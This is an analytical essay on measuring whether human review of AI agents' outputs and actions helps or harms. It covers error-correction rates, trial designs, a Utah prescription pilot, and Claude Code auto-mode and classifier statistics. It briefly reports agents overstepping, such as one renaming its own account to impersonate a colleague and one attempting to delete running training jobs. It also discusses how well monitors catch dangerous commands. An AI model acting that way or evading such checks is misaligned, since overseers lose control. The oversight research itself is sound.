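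Pressure can also push reviewers towards agreement. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The judges may have been choosing what would be easiest to defend. If a company counts its reviewers' edits, they may find it easier to defend making an edit than leaving the agent's output unchanged.

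### Whether better agents make review harmful

As an agent makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to overturn by mistake. If they keep overturning correct outputs at the same rate, review will eventually do more harm than good.

In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected 48% of the wrong first readings and overturned 5.2% of the right ones. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 outputs from each of four hypothetical agents.

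| Agent's errors | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 119 | 39 | 170 |
| 100 | 48 | 47 | 99 |
| 50 | 24 | 49 | 75 |
| 10 | 5 | 51 | 56 |

Review removes about a third of the worst agent's errors, makes almost no difference to an agent with 100 errors, and gives the best agent's work more than five times as many errors as before. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes real reviewers only if several assumptions hold.

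Reviewers probably adjust as an agent improves, but perhaps not by enough. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists raised only somewhat fewer false alarms in routine work, where cancer was rare, than in a laboratory test where half the mammograms showed it. If an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer corrects half of them, review improves the outcome only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 5 of the 990 correct outputs. Some people do intervene very rarely; Claude Code users, for example, reject only 3% of permission prompts. But reviewers who seldom intervene are also likely to correct fewer errors.

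The argument also assumes that reviewers know nothing the agent doesn't. In the urgent care study, the AI's and physician's ratings differed, with at least one inadequate or worse, in 111 visits. The physician did better in 40 of them. In about 6% of the 111, the physician did better because the patient's account was inconsistent or had changed since the chat, and in about 4% because the AI's diagnosis was wrong, for example when the video showed something the chat had not.

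Better agents could gain some of this advantage by looking at the patient themselves. But they are less likely to learn everything about what a user wants, so reviewers who provide that information can improve even a very accurate agent's work. Reviewers may only need to tell the agent and let it make the change.

People also don't have to review every output. In Norway, the two radiologists discussed only about 10% of the mammograms, and about 6% of the women in that group had a cancer found at that screening. Most of the flags were therefore false alarms that discussion could correct, even though the great majority of women were correctly cleared without any discussion. The error rate that matters is the rate among the outputs people review, which can stay high as an agent improves if the organisation has a good way to find the doubtful ones.

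An organisation can also limit who may override the agent. The bail results suggest that a few reviewers improve on the agent's decisions even when most do not. A few people will have good past records by luck, so the organisation would need to check that the reviewers it chooses still beat the agent on new cases.

The table also treats all errors as equally bad. Review could be worthwhile despite introducing many small errors if it prevented a few disasters. The urgent care study offers little evidence of such a benefit. Raters considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The physicians did better in about a third of the visits where the AI's advice was potentially harmful. But in another 2.8% of all visits, the physicians' decisions were potentially harmful and the AI's were better.

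This comparison excludes 133 visits in which the AI was uncertain whether the patient needed emergency care. In those visits, it suggested considering an emergency referral and withheld its other recommendations. These were probably among the cases where a physician was most useful. An agent that hands its uncertain cases to a person could make review more valuable in those cases and give people less reason to change the rest of its work.

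An agent's worst errors when it takes actions are often single steps, such as deleting a database, which a reviewer can prevent by refusing permission. A mistaken refusal usually causes a delay, although refusing an urgent security update could be much worse. But a reviewer who mistakenly rewrites a correct answer leaves a wrong one in its place. As agents improve, it could therefore make sense to keep letting people stop them but ask for evidence, such as a failed test, before a reviewer replaces their work.

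## Comparing outcomes with and without review

Many companies have people check their agents' work, but few seem to have tested what those people contribute. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 31 respondents with a working agent who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge its output. In answer to another question, 39% said they had compared their agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or a human worker. Those comparisons don't measure the effect of review, and none of the paper's 13 findings mentions a team that compared the same agent with and without its reviewers.

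Some teams could have compared outcomes with and without review fairly easily. Three quarters of those interviewed had no standard set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B testing, which gives different users different versions of a product at random. A team that can A/B test a new prompt can probably test a review step the same way. Other teams had a model rate its confidence in each output, sent the low-confidence ones to experts, and checked a random sample of the rest. That sample shows how often the outputs that normally skip review are wrong.

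### What would have happened anyway

The effect of reviewing a case depends on its counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same case without review:

effect of review = outcome with review − outcome without review

Each case happens either with review or without it, so nobody can directly observe the effect of review on a single case. Researchers can still estimate the average effect over many cases if they have a fair stand-in for the missing outcome.

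Unreviewed cases usually don't show how the reviewed cases would have turned out without review, because companies tend to review their riskiest work. Suppose review cuts the error rate on risky cases from 12% to 8%, and routine cases have an error rate of 2% without review. The reviewed cases still have four times the error rate of the unreviewed ones, so someone who compared the two groups might conclude that review does harm.

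Other safeguards can remain when human review is removed, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which ones to include in the comparison. For example, if an automated test would have caught a bug an hour later, the reviewer who found it first saved an hour but didn't keep the bug out of the product.

### Grading both versions

One way to recover the missing outcome is to keep the agent's original work:

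1. Save the agent's finished output before the reviewer sees it.
2. Let the reviewer work as usual, and save the result.
3. Remove names, comments and tracked changes, and give both versions to judges in random order.
4. Have the judges mark each version right or wrong against a reference standard.
5. Calculate the net correction across all the cases reviewed, including those the reviewer left alone.

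The AMIE study used a similar design when physicians judged medical notes before and after an overseer had edited them.

Judges only need to grade the outputs that the reviewer changed, since an unchanged output is equally right or wrong with or without review.

Removing names may not hide which version is which. If an agent writes long sentences and its reviewer always shortens them, the judges will soon notice, and they may prefer whatever they think a person wrote. The evaluator can test the blinding by asking the judges to guess which version came from the reviewer. The blinding has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

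### Waiving review at random

The second design skips review for some cases, chosen by chance:

1. Pick a type of work where mistakes are cheap or easy to undo.
2. When a case is ready for review, let a random number decide whether anyone reviews it.
3. Follow all the cases for the same length of time, and have someone who doesn't know which ones had a review judge the outcomes.
4. Compare the two groups as originally assigned, even if a busy reviewer skipped some cases.

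The last step prevents reviewers from distorting the comparison by skipping the cases that look hardest.

This design measures the quality of the final output and other effects of review, such as delays to urgent work. It can also cover reviewers who approve individual actions while the agent is still working.

The main weakness of waiving some reviews is that a company can only do it where it can tolerate mistakes, so the results may not apply to riskier work. Reviewers who check internal summaries carelessly may be much more careful with payments, or they may be better at checking summaries because they know more about them. Waiving half the reviews also gives reviewers half as much to read, which may make them more careful than usual. The company could avoid this by giving them other cases to keep their workload constant.

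Deciding what is easy to undo takes some care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to contact a colleague named Alex Turner through a simulated company's chat system. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Alex, sent its question to somebody else, and waited for an answer until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier state wouldn't have changed the account name back.

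Even when a company can undo a mistake, the agent may repeat it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model classified only 35 as fixable by restoring the agent's own state to just before the error. It attributed 56 to a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### How many cases each design needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether review reduces an agent's error rate from 10% to 7.5%. By convention, researchers often plan for 80% power and 5% significance, which means the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists, and a 5% chance of appearing to find an effect if review has none.

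For two randomised groups, the usual formula is:

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with review, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If the error rate is 10% without review and 7.5% with it, the required sample size is 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0694) ÷ 0.000625, or about 2,000 cases in each group.

Grading both versions of each case takes far fewer. Suppose review corrects 4% of the outputs and makes 1.5% worse, which gives the same drop of 2.5 points. Only these 5.5% of cases help to show whether review does more good than harm. Corrections make up a share q = 4 ÷ 5.5, or 73%, of them, and the study has to distinguish this from an even split:

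cases with a changed outcome = [0.98 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − 0.5)² ≈ 36

If 5.5% of cases have changed outcomes, the company needs about 650 cases to expect 36 of them. It needs nearly 700 to allow for getting fewer than expected by chance.

| Error rate without and with review | Corrected and made worse | Two randomised groups | Both versions graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 6.5% and 1.5% | 430 each | 220 |
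| 10% and 7.5% | 4% and 1.5% | 2,000 each | 650 |
| 1% and 0.75% | 0.4% and 0.15% | 22,000 each | 6,500 |

The paired design needs fewer cases because it compares each case with itself. With separate groups, one group may get harder cases by chance, and it takes many cases for such differences to even out. The difference in grading work is even larger. In the middle row, if reviewers change 6% of outputs, judges would grade about 40 pairs, compared with 4,000 separate outputs for the randomised groups.

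To evaluate the review of a very good agent, a small team might need years to collect the 6,500 cases in the last row. It could still use seeded errors to test whether its reviewers notice problems, but that wouldn't show how often they make correct work worse.

### When there is no original to grade

The paired design requires a finished version that the reviewer hasn't influenced, and none exists if the reviewer edits the agent's plan or stops one of its early actions. This is a serious limitation for long tasks. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, so a reviewer who caught it promptly would have influenced most of the agent's work.

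A company can sometimes estimate what would have happened without review by copying the agent and its whole environment just before the review, then letting the copy continue alone. But agents don't always do the same thing twice, so if the reviewed run succeeds and the copy fails, the difference may be due to chance. The company would need to run many pairs or several copies of each case.

Copying also fails when the outcome depends on other people. Judges can grade two versions of an email to an angry customer, but the customer receives only one, so nobody can find out how the customer would have answered the other. In such cases, skipping review at random is the better option if the stakes are low enough.

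### Removing review in stages

A company can also begin by reviewing everything and then review less as evidence accumulates. Utah planned to do this with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

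1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals every month.

In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

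Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months:

| AI system's decision | Share of requests | Reviewing doctor agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the renewal | 72% | 91% |
| Pass the request to a doctor | 28% | 69% |

The reviewing doctors disagreed with the system on about 15% of all requests. When they wouldn't approve a renewal that the system had recommended, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought approval was appropriate. This figure favors the system, because the second doctor apparently saw only the renewals that the first had declined to approve, so the second opinion could only raise the figure.

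The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides on the state's pilots, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as with one another. This is encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic, and agreement rates don't show what happened to the patients. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate". But a doctor had authorised every renewal, so the lack of incidents doesn't show how safe the system would be alone. The sample is also small. Even if none of the first 250 patients would have had a dangerous renewal, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit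 is three divided by the number of patients.

The second phase could reveal much more, because patients would already have their medicine by the time a doctor objected. Researchers could then see what happened after renewals that an earlier review would have stopped. If the first-phase rates held and each of the 1,000 patients made one request, there would be about 65 such renewals. But a doctor who spotted a dangerous one would presumably phone the patient rather than wait. Fierce Healthcare describes a different second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases, which would leave six or seven of these renewals to study.

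A simple comparison of the two phases also can't isolate the effect of review, because the state has already removed one drug from the list and Doctronic can adjust its system between phases. Better results in the second phase might have nothing to do with the change in review. One solution is to randomly move half the patients into the second phase at first, while doctors continue to review the other half's renewals in advance.

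Follow-up would need to be long enough to catch slow harms. The American College of Physicians objected in a letter to AI renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The harm from missing that chance might not appear for months. The pilot agreement's benchmarks mostly cover approval, agreement, speed and satisfaction. Clinical outcomes are left to an annual review, although the pilot lasts only 12 months.

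In October, Utah announced more health pilots, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The evaluators could ask for random assignment before the pilots begin.

### What a blocked action would have done

A company can usually find out whether an approved action did harm, but it can't find out whether a blocked action would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the reviewer's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. It is closely related to verification bias in medical studies.

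If a reviewer blocks 50 of an agent's 1,000 attempted actions and 10 of the other 950 turn out to be harmful, the agent may have attempted anywhere from 10 to 60 harmful actions, and the reviewer may have prevented anywhere from 0 to 50 of them.

Estimating the missing outcomes from similar actions that the reviewer approved can be unreliable, because reviewers may block an action for reasons that aren't in the log, such as a phone call about a suspicious supplier. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this kind of private information produces misleading evaluations.

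*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets an exact answer only by assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. The second assumption fails if, for example, reviewers block every payment to a new supplier, because the log then has no record of how such payments turn out.

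A company that can tolerate some unreviewed actions can solve this problem by waiving review at random. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions, and coin flips send half of them to a reviewer. The 1,000 unreviewed actions all go ahead, and 40 do harm. The reviewer approves 900 of the other 1,000, and 10 of those do harm. Because the split was random, the reviewed group probably also started with about 40 harmful actions, so about 30 of the 100 actions the reviewer blocked were harmful and about 70 were harmless.

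For more dangerous actions, nobody would want to waive review. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, provide a method for cases where a person has to make every decision. The statistician Kosuke Imai is one of the researchers. They randomise whether the person sees an AI recommendation, then compare the two groups' decisions. The same method could test a new warning screen for people who review agents:

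| Per 1,000 actions | With warnings | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, harmful | 10 | 30 |
| Approved, harmless | 890 | 920 |
| Blocked | 100 | 50 |

Nobody knows how many of the blocked actions in either group were harmless. But because the groups are random, each should have started with about the same number of harmless actions. Reviewers with warnings approved 30 fewer harmless actions, so they must have wrongly blocked 30 more. They also let 20 fewer harmful actions through. The warnings therefore added 10 errors, but they are still worthwhile if letting a harmful action through is more than one and a half times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

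This works only if the randomisation affects the outcome through the reviewer's decision alone. If the agent could see the warnings and changed its later behaviour in response, the comparison would no longer isolate their effect on the reviewer.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from an algorithm that used the defendant's age and criminal history. In every hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, but didn't make the decisions more accurate.

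No defendant had their bail set by the algorithm alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how well it would have done. Even so, the range showed that for missed court dates and new violent crime, following the algorithm would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to a judge who had seen its advice. The algorithm was too harsh, recommending cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

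If we treat the algorithm as the first reader and the judge as its reviewer, this is evidence that review helped. It contrasts with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies used different algorithms, courts and measures of success, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither result could have been safely applied to the other court.

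*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the method by D'Amour (2025), attributes the problem to using data from the same decision process that researchers hope to improve. Unlike courts, software companies can often avoid this problem by trying a blocked command on a copy of the system.

### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published an analysis of real use that shows how hard it is to compare outcomes without randomisation. It looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

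Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a program makes most of these decisions, the figure was 2.4%. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode may well be safer, but users in this comparison chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still advises users to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If users follow this advice, a larger share of manual sessions will involve systems where an action can do serious harm. Manual approval could then have a higher rate of harm even if it were safer for any given job.

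The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. A hypothetical example shows why this matters:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| **Sessions with serious unintended harm** | **32** | **48** |

In this example, auto mode has a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions in total. That could happen if the safety systems often flagged sessions where the program had blocked something, since many of those would contain an attempt but no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so either mode could actually have had fewer harmful sessions.

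Model grading adds another uncertainty. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes in both modes, it will mostly make the difference between them harder to detect. But the session record may reveal which mode was used, and a user's approval of a command could affect whether the grader labels the harm as something the user asked for. People could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions with the approval prompts removed.

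Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. This comparison has a similar weakness, because productive developers may be quicker to adopt a time-saving feature.

A company that is changing its default mode could run a fairer test by giving the new default to a random half of new accounts and comparing harm across all sessions, not just flagged ones. It would keep each account in its original group even if the user later changed modes. This test would still only compare checking by a person with checking by a program. To measure the effect of either against no check at all, the company would need a third group without checks, which it should probably confine to test environments.

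### Effects that comparing cases misses

All these designs measure how review affects the cases in the study, but review can also change later cases. Doctronic's agreement provides for feeding clinical outcomes back into the system's training. Its reviewing doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the requests it passed to them, and the company has said it can tune the system to approve more in response.

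Review can also help engineers improve the agent, but a trial that randomises individual cases will miss this benefit because the improved agent handles both the reviewed and unreviewed cases. Suppose an agent's error rate is 10% without review and 7.5% with it. The reviewers' findings help engineers reduce the agent's own error rate to 4%, and review then brings it down to 3%. The measured benefit of review shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 1, even though review also helped reduce the agent's own error rate by 6 points. To measure the whole effect, a company could randomise entire teams, each with its own copy of the agent, and use review findings to improve only some of the copies.

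Feedback can also do harm if reviewers are wrong about which cases the system handles too cautiously, because tuning the system to suit them will spread their mistake to patients whose cases they never see. A company should check a sample of reviews against outcomes before using them to tune the system.

Review can also change how users behave. A user who expects someone to look at an agent's work may give it more careful instructions, or decide not to try something forbidden. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system for the pilot found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. Fewer people may attempt such misuse while a doctor checks every request, so results from the first phase could underestimate how common it would be once doctors no longer do so. But people may also become less careful if they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes.

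If an organisation waits until the agent has finished and then decides at random whether to review its work, the comparison hides both effects, because everyone expected a possible review. The organisation could measure them by telling some teams in advance that nobody will check certain low-risk work. Reviewing only a tenth of cases can still deter carelessness if people can't predict which ones will be checked, since they then have a reason to be careful with all of them.

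Finally, review can make a particular person responsible for a decision. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether a company behind an AI system would have the same responsibility, because courts have rarely considered the question. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and its agreement with Utah preserves patients' right to sue the company.

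Accountability can be a good reason to keep a reviewer who seldom changes anything, because an injured patient needs someone to hold responsible. But a doctor's signature provides accountability whether or not the doctor read the request carefully. If accountability is the main reason for a review step, an organisation should say so rather than present the signature as evidence that the step makes patients safer.

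## What a review step is worth

A comparison of outcomes with and without review measures its effect on one agent doing one kind of work. To predict the effect after the agent improves or the work changes, an organisation needs three rates:

- e, the agent's error rate before review
- c, the share of the agent's errors that review corrects
- b, the share of its right outputs that review makes wrong

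net correction = e × c − (1 − e) × b

The first part counts corrections and the second counts introduced errors. An organisation that grades outputs before and after review can estimate all three rates from the same cases. Researchers who study how AI models revise their own answers use the same two rates. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the two, and Liu and Meng (2026) independently defined an "Error Correction Rate" and an "Error Introduction Rate".

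### The break-even error rate

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × b, which means that:

e > b ÷ (b + c)

Suppose reviewers correct half of the errors and spoil 2% of the right outputs. The break-even error rate is then 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%.

| Agent's error rate | Corrected per 100 outputs | Introduced per 100 outputs | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.8 | −3.2 |
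| 3.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

Telling reviewers to intervene less doesn't necessarily help. If they intervene half as often on both right and wrong outputs, c falls to 25% and b to 1%, and the break-even rate is still 3.8%. Reviewers have to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones to be useful with a better agent. The break-even rate was just under 10% for the radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study.

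Just as c combines detecting errors with repairing them, b has two parts in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a study of ways to correct AI models' claims about chemistry:

b = share of right outputs flagged × share of those that revision makes wrong

So b depends on both the reviewer and whoever revises the answer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), an AI model reviewed its own answers and rejected 18 of the right ones (35%). When it revised those 18, it gave the same right answer again in 15 cases and a wrong one in 3, so b was only about 6%. If every mistaken rejection had produced a wrong answer, the model would have done worse than with no review. A person's mistaken rejections could easily do more damage, because an agent may be more likely to change a right answer when its user objects.

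Self-review found more errors than review by a model from a different family, but only the other model's review improved accuracy significantly. Self-review took 6.6 rejections to produce one useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other model's review.

Similar reviewers can correct and introduce errors at very different rates. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell when a simulator's errors matter. When the models reviewed their own choices, GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and introduced 10 errors, while the related GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and introduced 15 errors.

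### Weighing errors by their cost

Net correction treats all errors as equally bad and reviewers' time as free. A fuller calculation is:

value of review = harm prevented − harm introduced − cost of reviewing time − cost of delay

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 200 of them wrong. Reviewers with the rates above correct 100 errors and introduce 196, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 296. But one of the errors they catch would have deleted a customer database, which would have cost $100,000. Every other error costs $50. Each review takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $90 an hour, and the delay costs another $1.

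| | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster prevented | 1 | +$100,000 |
| Ordinary errors corrected | 99 | +$4,950 |
| Errors introduced | 196 | −$9,800 |
| Reviewing time | 83 hours | −$7,500 |
| Delay | 10,000 waits | −$10,000 |
| **Total** | | **+$77,650** |

Review increases the number of errors by nearly half but is still well worth keeping. Without the disaster, it would lose $22,350, so it pays for itself if reviewers stop a disaster of this size more than about once in every 45,000 actions.

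This is probably the best argument for reviewing a very accurate agent, but it requires evidence that reviewers catch disasters specifically. The testers in Anthropic's seeded-command experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewers in the example were no better at catching disasters, and there were one potential disaster in every 10,000 actions, they would prevent $13,600 of harm on average. Review would then cost about $9,000 more than it saved, even if reviewers caught half of the ordinary errors.

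Harm is difficult to quantify. Anthropic's severity scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Such a scale helps sort errors, but adding the scores makes little sense, because ten errors of severity 1 are not as bad as one of severity 10.

The cost of some disasters is fairly clear. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of GPUs, and the company could presumably estimate the cost of the computing time it would have lost. Leaked medical records are much harder to put a price on. For harms like that, an organisation can instead set a maximum acceptable probability and choose the cheapest form of review that keeps the risk below it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows for such a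 limit in READY, its framework for working out how much human review an agent needs.

### What other checks already catch

The marginal value of review is what it adds to the checks already in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the published counts show how much each would add to the other.

| Checks in place | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
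|---|---|---|
| Testers only | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier only | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers stop 143 commands if there is no other check, but add only 6 if the classifier is already running.

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 5% of those. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 200, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. The plausible range for the 5% figure is about 2% to 11%.

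The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and the classifier. Multiplying the miss rates of layered checks can therefore underestimate how many errors get past all of them. Here, multiplication predicts that 9.5% of the commands would get past both checks, and 10.4% did. The difference is small because the testers caught so little. It could be larger with two better checks that each miss 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, 1% of errors would get past both, but if the second check missed half of what got past the first, 5% would.

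These data don't measure false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block by the classifier, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. The testers also worked without the classifier, and people who know a program is checking too might pay less attention, or more if it leaves them with fewer prompts.

How much human review adds depends on the other checks in place. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic failures, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A person reviewing the actions the classifier allowed would then have had fewer of these attacks to catch.

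A second check is more likely to add something if it uses different evidence from the first. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The AI model that annotated the runs judged that an independent check of the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, and that human review could have caught 33%. These figures are guesses, since nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will probably miss the evidence the agent ignored.

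Adding one check can also remove another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main American food-aid programme. In its combined system, cases that the AI flags go to a reviewer and then skip the ordinary review, while unflagged cases remain eligible for it. If reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors among flagged cases instead of all of them, 24 jurisdictions reach the target instead of 27. An organisation could avoid some of this loss by keeping flagged cases in the pool for ordinary review, but this would take more reviewing time.

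### What review costs

Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as determining whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the researchers calculated what would happen if a person reviewed every case below a chosen confidence level.

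| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts right without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases to review for 76% reliability | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Minimum reviewer accuracy needed | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Reliability here is the share of final verdicts that are right. A system qualified only if the researchers could be 95% confident that it met the target. For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, which adds 24 hours of work if each review takes 15 minutes.

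Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better distinguishes its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy, so an organisation can't infer it from a leaderboard.

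Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of these cases right, whatever the agent had concluded. No person reviewed the cases. In the formula, the assumption makes c 90% and b 10%, so reviewing a case improves its expected accuracy only if the agent has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The last row of the table shows how far reviewers' accuracy could fall below 90% before each system failed to qualify.

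Comparisons at a single target can also mislead, because a system may offer few usable confidence cut-offs. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available cut-off produced much higher reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

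Reviewing everything may be impossible. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that reading all of their agents' output would take the company's non-technical employees half of their working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses the estimates by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
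|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading at 250 words a minute could read about 9% of the output. That speed is reasonable for ordinary prose but much too fast for checking code. Much of the output probably doesn't need a human reader, though, and Anthropic's staff use agents far more than most people do.

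Review can also delay an agent's work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in Anthropic's Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for human input. Review can't account for all of this, since a user may be in a meeting or deciding what to ask for next. The wait also matters little unless someone needs the agent's work, and Hochstein points out that the Anthropic paper doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

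*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, raises the more basic objection that an organisation can't have both the productivity gains of automated analysis and meaningful human review of it, because proper review takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free up. This is persuasive for a summary of a long case file, where a reviewer may have to read the whole file to notice an omission. It is less persuasive when checking is much quicker than doing the work. If a report takes four hours to write and one hour to check, review uses only a quarter of the time saved. The objection is also weaker if people review only some of the work.

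### Choosing which cases to review

An organisation can estimate the expected gain from reviewing each case:

expected gain = chance of error × c × cost of error − chance of no error × b × cost of spoiling it − cost of time and delay

The table applies this to four hypothetical kinds of work. Reviewers again fix 50% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs, their time costs $1 a minute, and delay costs nothing.

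| Work | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Cost of spoiling a right output | Review time | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files on a live system | 0.5% | $20,000 | $20 | 1 minute | +$48.60 |
| Paying a new supplier | 3% | $5,000 | $50 | 5 minutes | +$69.03 |
| Emailing a customer | 10% | $40 | $40 | 2 minutes | −$0.72 |
| Writing an internal report | 20% | $200 | $200 | 30 minutes | −$13.20 |

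A reviewer who can't check everything should start with the deletions. They have the lowest error rate, but reviewing them produces about $50 of benefit a minute before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time, compared with about $15 for the payments. Reviewing the reports costs more than it saves, even though they have the highest error rate.

Agents don't currently do this ranking well. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared their requests for attention to those of children who sound as worried about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger.

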